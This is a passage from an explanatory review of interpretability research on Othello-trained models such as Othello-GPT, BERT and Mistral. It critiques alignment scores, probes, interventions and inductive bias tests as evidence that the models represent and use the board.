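The alignment test improves on the earlier one in several ways. Chen and colleagues explain how they matched vectors of different lengths: they used PCA to reduce both sets to the length of the shorter one. They fitted each map on 3,079 partial games and kept 770 others for testing. They also aligned the networks before any training on the Othello task, which provides the baseline missing from the 2025 study of seven models. These are the supervised scores (in %) by number of training games:

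| Pair | 0 games | 1,000 games | 5,000 games | 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and Othello-GPT | 86.0 | 62.0 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| BERT and VisOthello | 83.9 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| Othello-GPT and VisOthello | 83.1 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 82.4 |
| BERT and ResNet-18 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| Othello-GPT and ResNet-18 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| VisOthello and ResNet-18 | 11.6 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 39.0 |

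Similarity improves with more training data in the three pairs that include ResNet-18, but the other three pairs have their highest scores before training. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that similarity generally improves with more data. BERT and Othello-GPT drop from 86.0% to 62.0% after the first 1,000 games and never come close to 86.0% again. The unsupervised scores follow the same pattern, with these three pairs falling from 87–91% before training to 63–82% at the end.

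A constant part in the vectors probably doesn't explain the high starting scores, because PCA normally includes centring, which would remove it. An untrained network's vectors may instead vary mainly with simple things, such as the length of the partial game, and two sets of vectors that vary in so few ways are easy to align. Training would then add information that differs between networks and lower the score. Whatever the reason, two networks that have learned nothing about Othello can score 86% on a test closely related to Yuan and Søgaard's. Scores between 69% and 97% are therefore weak evidence that training made their models alike.

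The pairs with ResNet-18 provide better evidence of convergence because their similarity rises with training. The score for BERT and ResNet-18 goes up by nine points, although BERT receives only move lists and ResNet-18 only pictures. The final score is still low, and the increase may again come from similar outputs, since both networks learn to predict the next move. The unsupervised score is higher than the supervised one in 33 of the 36 comparisons, so the odd result for BART and Mistral may reflect a general problem with the method.

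### One network, several sets of rules

*MetaOthello* uses stronger tests to study a related question, whether a single network trained on two games uses one board representation for both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained eight-layer GPT models on 40 million games each, half from ordinary Othello and half from a variant. They then trained linear probes for each game and compared the probes' directions, such as those for "C3 is mine" in the two games.

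| Variant | Difference from ordinary Othello | Similarity before alignment | Similarity after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | A move flips only the two outermost outflanked discs | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Different starting position; moves must be next to one's own disc; outflanked discs disappear | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | Same rules, but the words for the squares are scrambled | About 0.03 | 0.98 |

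The aligned directions score clearly above the baseline of 0.68 for shuffled vectors. They also come from probes for the state of particular squares, so the similarity is in how the models represent the board rather than in whatever varies most in the network.

Chawla and his colleagues also tested the shared representation by editing squares as Nanda and colleagues had done, but with directions from the other game's probe. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as effectively as edits made with the game's own probe, even for DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar to those of ordinary Othello before alignment.

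For Iago, they also fitted a single orthogonal map between the network's vectors for the two games, pooling vectors from all layers. They gave the network an ordinary Othello game, applied the map at one layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. Applying the map at any of the first seven layers produced almost perfect predictions for Iago. Without the map, the score was −2.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing.

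At the eighth and last layer, the map worked well for the first prediction but less well as the game went on. *MetaOthello* explains that a change at this point can only relabel the output, because the network has already finished computing in the other game's terms. This is another reason not to rely on final layers when looking for a shared board.

The sharing also has limits when a move sequence is legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank but leads to different boards. Long sequences of this kind almost never come from DelFlank games in training. On these sequences, the fifth-layer probe for the ordinary board is about 99% accurate, while accuracy for the DelFlank board's probe falls to about 67%. The network mostly keeps the board of the more likely game, and its representation of the other board degrades.

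These results concern two games inside one network, where reusing weights has an obvious benefit. They don't show that separately trained networks learn the same representation. Chawla and his co-authors also used only one network design and trained each model once.

Model stitching is a similar test between separate networks. The researcher maps one model's vectors into another model and checks whether the second model can continue the computation. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that this works between language models of different sizes from the same family. Probes and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's representations to change its behaviour, also transfer between the models.

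A researcher could map GPT-2's middle-layer vectors into Mistral and check whether Mistral still predicts legal moves, or use GPT-2's direction for a disc on C4 to change Mistral's predictions. Success would show that Mistral can use what GPT-2 represents, which a cosine score cannot show. Yuan and Søgaard did not try this with any pair of models.

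## Does the evidence show that the models represent the board and use it?

The evidence shows that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. It doesn't show this for the seven models that Yuan and Søgaard trained, because none of their experiments reads the state of a square from a model or changes it. Two models can agree with each other without representing the board, for example if both track the move number. A model can also encode the board in a way that a probe can read but work out its moves from something else, so only an intervention can show that the model uses what the probe reads.

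The alignment scores measure only agreement. Yuan and Søgaard also report a figure for "unsupervised grounding" and a test of which squares have similar vectors, both meant to connect the models to the board itself.

### The 99% figure

Yuan and Søgaard write in their abstract that all the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They explain that a model trained only to play Othello, without pictures or other kinds of data, "can identify the right positions on a board". This would be much more direct evidence than a similarity between two models.

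However, no table or described experiment in the paper reports this 99% figure. The alignment table compares models with each other, not with a board, and its highest score is 97.2%. Readers can't give the 99% any weight without knowing what the models had to identify and what counted as correct.

Any such test is also limited because the SYNTHETIC games don't determine which way round the board is. If you rotate the starting board by 180 degrees, or reflect it in either long diagonal, every disc lands on a disc of its own colour. Renaming all the squares in the same way would therefore leave the statistics of random play unchanged, so a model trained on these games can't learn which of four orientations people use when they label a corner A1. It can recover the layout only up to such a renaming, and Yuan and Søgaard do write "up to isomorphism" in the diagram of their method.

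### Squares with similar vectors

Yuan and Søgaard call their other test latent move projection. For a partial game, they took the model's top choice for the next move and found the three squares whose vectors were closest to its vector. If the model has learned the board's layout, these squares should be near the predicted move on the board. In the examples they discuss, which come from the two best models, the closest square was next to the predicted move. They conclude that the models capture the spatial relationships between squares.

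The paper shows only examples, with no statistic over many games. A square away from the edge and the centre has eight neighbours among the 59 other squares where a player can place a disc, so a random ranking would put a neighbour first about 14% of the time. Two such results in a row are unlikely to be luck, but Yuan and Søgaard don't explain how they chose the examples. They also mention that BART often predicts adjacent squares and gets many of these moves wrong, so representing which squares are close together doesn't guarantee legal moves.

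A better version of the test would cover all 60 squares, count how often the closest vector belongs to a neighbour, and compare the result with a simple baseline computed from the move lists. The baseline matters because every legal move is next to a disc already on the board, so neighbouring squares tend to become playable at around the same time. Language models give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so they could do the same for neighbouring squares without tracking any discs.

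Li and colleagues got a jumbled grid from an untrained network. That network had learned nothing about Othello, so the pattern must have come from the games and from the labels used to train the probes. Their plots used probe directions, while Yuan and Søgaard compared the vectors for moves, so the control doesn't apply exactly to the later study. But it shows that a rough grid is weak evidence that a model represents the board unless the grid is clearly better than one from an untrained model. Yuan and Søgaard did not run latent move projection on an untrained model.

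Even a perfect score would show only that the models had learned the layout, which is the same in every game. The board state changes with every move and determines which moves are legal.

### Moves, squares and meaning

Yuan and Søgaard also present their results as a counter-example to the claim that models with only one kind of input cannot solve symbol grounding problems. The philosopher Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. It asks how symbols come to be about things in the world if each symbol is explained only by more symbols. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) illustrates it with a person alone in a foreign country whose only resource is a dictionary in the local language. Every definition leads to more words that the person doesn't understand.

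Yuan and Søgaard argue mainly against *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Yuan and Søgaard take their argument to imply that a text-only model cannot answer questions about pictures.

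Othello-GPT is good evidence against the view that such models can only store surface correlations. If a model can reconstruct the board from a list of moves, then form carries a lot of information about the world that produced it, and a model can extract that information without receiving a picture.

But a model can reconstruct the board without its words being grounded in a real one. Word 4 in its vocabulary has no connection to a square on a wooden board until a person supplies one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has an internal model of the game, but lists the convention that maps each move to a square among the "bridge principles" that link the internal model to the game. Because the board is symmetric, four different ways of assigning words to squares fit random games equally well, so the games alone can't determine which assignment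 is right.

The counter-example also does not address Bender and Koller's main concern, because an Othello move list has no speaker who intends to communicate something. None of the seven models answered a question about a picture. In their follow-up with pictures of the board, Chen, Yuan, Søgaard and their colleagues call the grounding of text-only models an open question, which is more reasonable.

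### How much of the board depends on flips?

Probes provide better evidence that a model encodes the board state, but their scores need a baseline. A record of which squares players have used is enough to show which squares are empty, because discs never leave the board. It also allows a decent guess at the colours, because some discs still have their original colour. Garg measured how accurately this kind of information predicts the board by training classifiers on who placed each disc and how long ago, without simulating any flips. A probe must beat the accuracy of these classifiers to show that the model has computed anything about flips.

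With linear classifiers, the floor is about 0.76 in absolute coding (black or white) and 0.80 in relative coding ("mine" or "yours"). The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg calls the gap between the floor and the ceiling the headroom, and computes the share of it that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In relative coding, a linear probe on Othello-GPT scores 0.986. This closes about 0.93 of the gap between 0.803 and a perfect score, since (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.93. The model's vectors therefore contain most of the information that flips add to the board.

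| Coding | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom recovered | Gain from adding the model's vector to the placement record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.762 | 0.745 | −7% | −0.001 |
| Relative | 0.803 | 0.986 | 93% | 0.180 |

In absolute coding, the linear probe scores slightly below the floor. As another check, the last column shows how much better a classifier did when Garg gave it both the placement record and the model's vector, rather than the record alone. In absolute coding, the vector adds nothing. So a linear probe that reads black and white with about 75% accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

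The nonlinear result is less clear. In Garg's appendix, a nonlinear probe in absolute coding reaches an accuracy of 0.89, which recovers 45% of the headroom above a slightly stronger floor of 0.80. But he trained his probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, so he treats this result as a lower bound. Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.983, which would recover about 91% of the headroom if their games had the same floor.

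*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The relative-coding result largely resolves this worry, because a linear classifier given the full placement record reaches at most 0.80, so the model must have done the rest of the computation.

The baseline depends on what information Garg included in the record. When the classifiers knew only the square and the move number, their best accuracy was 0.62. A cruder method that guessed some flips from simple patterns would score above 0.80, leaving less room for improvement. But it would have to be very good to explain a score of 0.986.

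### What the models carry over to new tasks

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether models that had learned to predict Othello moves would also rely on the board when learning a new task. If a model represents a game by its board, it should treat two move orders that lead to the same board alike in that task too.

They call their method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when it has only a few examples. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and built a dataset of 100 examples in which move sequences leading to the same board always had the same label. They then trained a copy of the model on this dataset and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 datasets and computed two scores. The same-board score is high if the model makes the same prediction for sequences that lead to the same board, and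 the different-board score is high if its predictions differ when the boards differ. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

They ran this test on their Transformer and their four recurrent and state-space networks. "Without" means that the network started the small tasks with random weights, and "with" means that it had first learned to predict Othello moves:

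| Network | Same-board score, without | Same-board score, with | Different-board score, without | Different-board score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Othello training raises the same-board score in every network except the Transformer, where it makes almost no difference. It lowers the different-board score in all five, so the trained networks more often treat different boards as the same.

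The models confuse two different boards more when the boards have the same legal moves. The trained Transformer's different-board score is 0.625 when the legal moves differ and 0.458 when they are the same. The other four networks show the same gap. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the set of legal next moves rather than the board itself.

This is a serious challenge to the idea that the models have a general-purpose picture of the board, but the test is quite demanding. The labels are random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have opposite labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that stores each square separately will make similar predictions for similar boards, which would lower its score even if it represented every board perfectly. The test also uses only ten-move openings, when most squares are still empty and many boards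 look alike.

The results are better on tasks with a sensible connection to the board. Vafa and colleagues trained the models to predict which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. Prior Othello training helped all five networks on all three tasks. The Transformer's accuracy on the first task rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. The legal moves alone don't reveal how many discs each player has, so the networks must have learned more about the board than which moves it allows.

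In the interventions, changing one disc in the model's representation made it predict the legal moves of the edited board. That is compatible with the inductive bias probe's result because the two tests measure different things. An intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged and shows what the model uses to predict the next move, while the inductive bias probe changes the weights and shows what the model learns from most easily.

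Interventions also test only the board features that affect legal moves. Lee and colleagues accepted an edit only if it changed the set of legal moves, which makes sense because they measured success by the model's predicted moves. A model would pass this test if it tracked the discs that affect legality precisely and the others poorly. Such a model would also confuse boards that have the same legal moves, an error that Vafa and colleagues found.

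The interventions have become more ambitious since 2023. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding up the individual edits, and the model's errors stayed close to zero. But they tried every combination of ten edit strengths for each test case, which makes success easier than using a single fixed strength. Still, these results would be hard to explain if the model did not use its representation of the board when choosing moves.

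### How Othello-GPT finds legal moves

Researchers usually describe Othello-GPT as working in two steps. Its earlier layers update an internal representation of the board, and its later layers use that representation to find legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined the second step in detail in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

Each layer of the model has 2,048 neurons, units that each output one number. For every neuron, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. A tree might test whether C3 is empty, then whether D4 is "yours", then whether E5 is "mine". If all three are true, a disc on C3 outflanks the one on D4, so the move is legal. In layer 5 (the sixth, counting from zero), trees with at most four questions in a row accounted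 for more than 70% of the variation in activity for each of 913 neurons.

They then checked whether the model uses these neurons. For each of the 60 squares, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and a different pattern as a control. They switched off the neurons that matched the first pattern and measured the model's predictions for both patterns. Outside the middle 16 squares, the probability of the legal move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the first pattern, but in only 0.76% of cases with the control.

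The effect is specific, which supports the account, but it is incomplete. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the network must contribute. About half the neurons in the layer don't fit a short rule. Some of them may combine more conditions than a small tree can express.

The outflanking rule is equivalent to a list of patterns, one for each direction and number of outflanked discs. There are 960 such patterns, an average of 16 per playable square, and a layer with 2,048 neurons has room for all of them. A network that detected every pattern would apply the rule perfectly, even without representing it in general form. Finding separate pattern detectors in a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks the rule. Othello-GPT makes occasional mistakes, so it must lack some of the patterns, or its detectors must interfere with one another.

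Cao and colleagues took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one, which either landed on an occupied square, outflanked nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the model's vector right after the move told legal from illegal moves 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

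Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the model's vector moves from one turn to the next, because the steps around an illegal move tend to be shorter than usual. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time. The steps may be shorter because a move that outflanks nothing also flips nothing, so the model has less to update. If so, the detector may be measuring how much the board changes rather than whether the move was legal. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and leave it to later work to test whether changing these vectors would make the model break the rules.

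Yuan and Søgaard also tested more directly whether the model's internal board follows the game. They collected 1,000 positions in which one legal move flips a particular disc and another leaves it alone. They gave the model each move in turn and used a probe to read the disc's colour. The two readings differed by about 14 on the probe's logarithmic scale. If the readings were evenly spaced around zero, the probe would be 99.9% confident in one colour after the first move and 99.9% confident in the other colour after the second. Both moves started from the same position, so the model must have computed which one flips the disc. A move therefore changes the model's internal board in the same way as the real one, which is close to what Yuan and Søgaard's definition of a world model requires.
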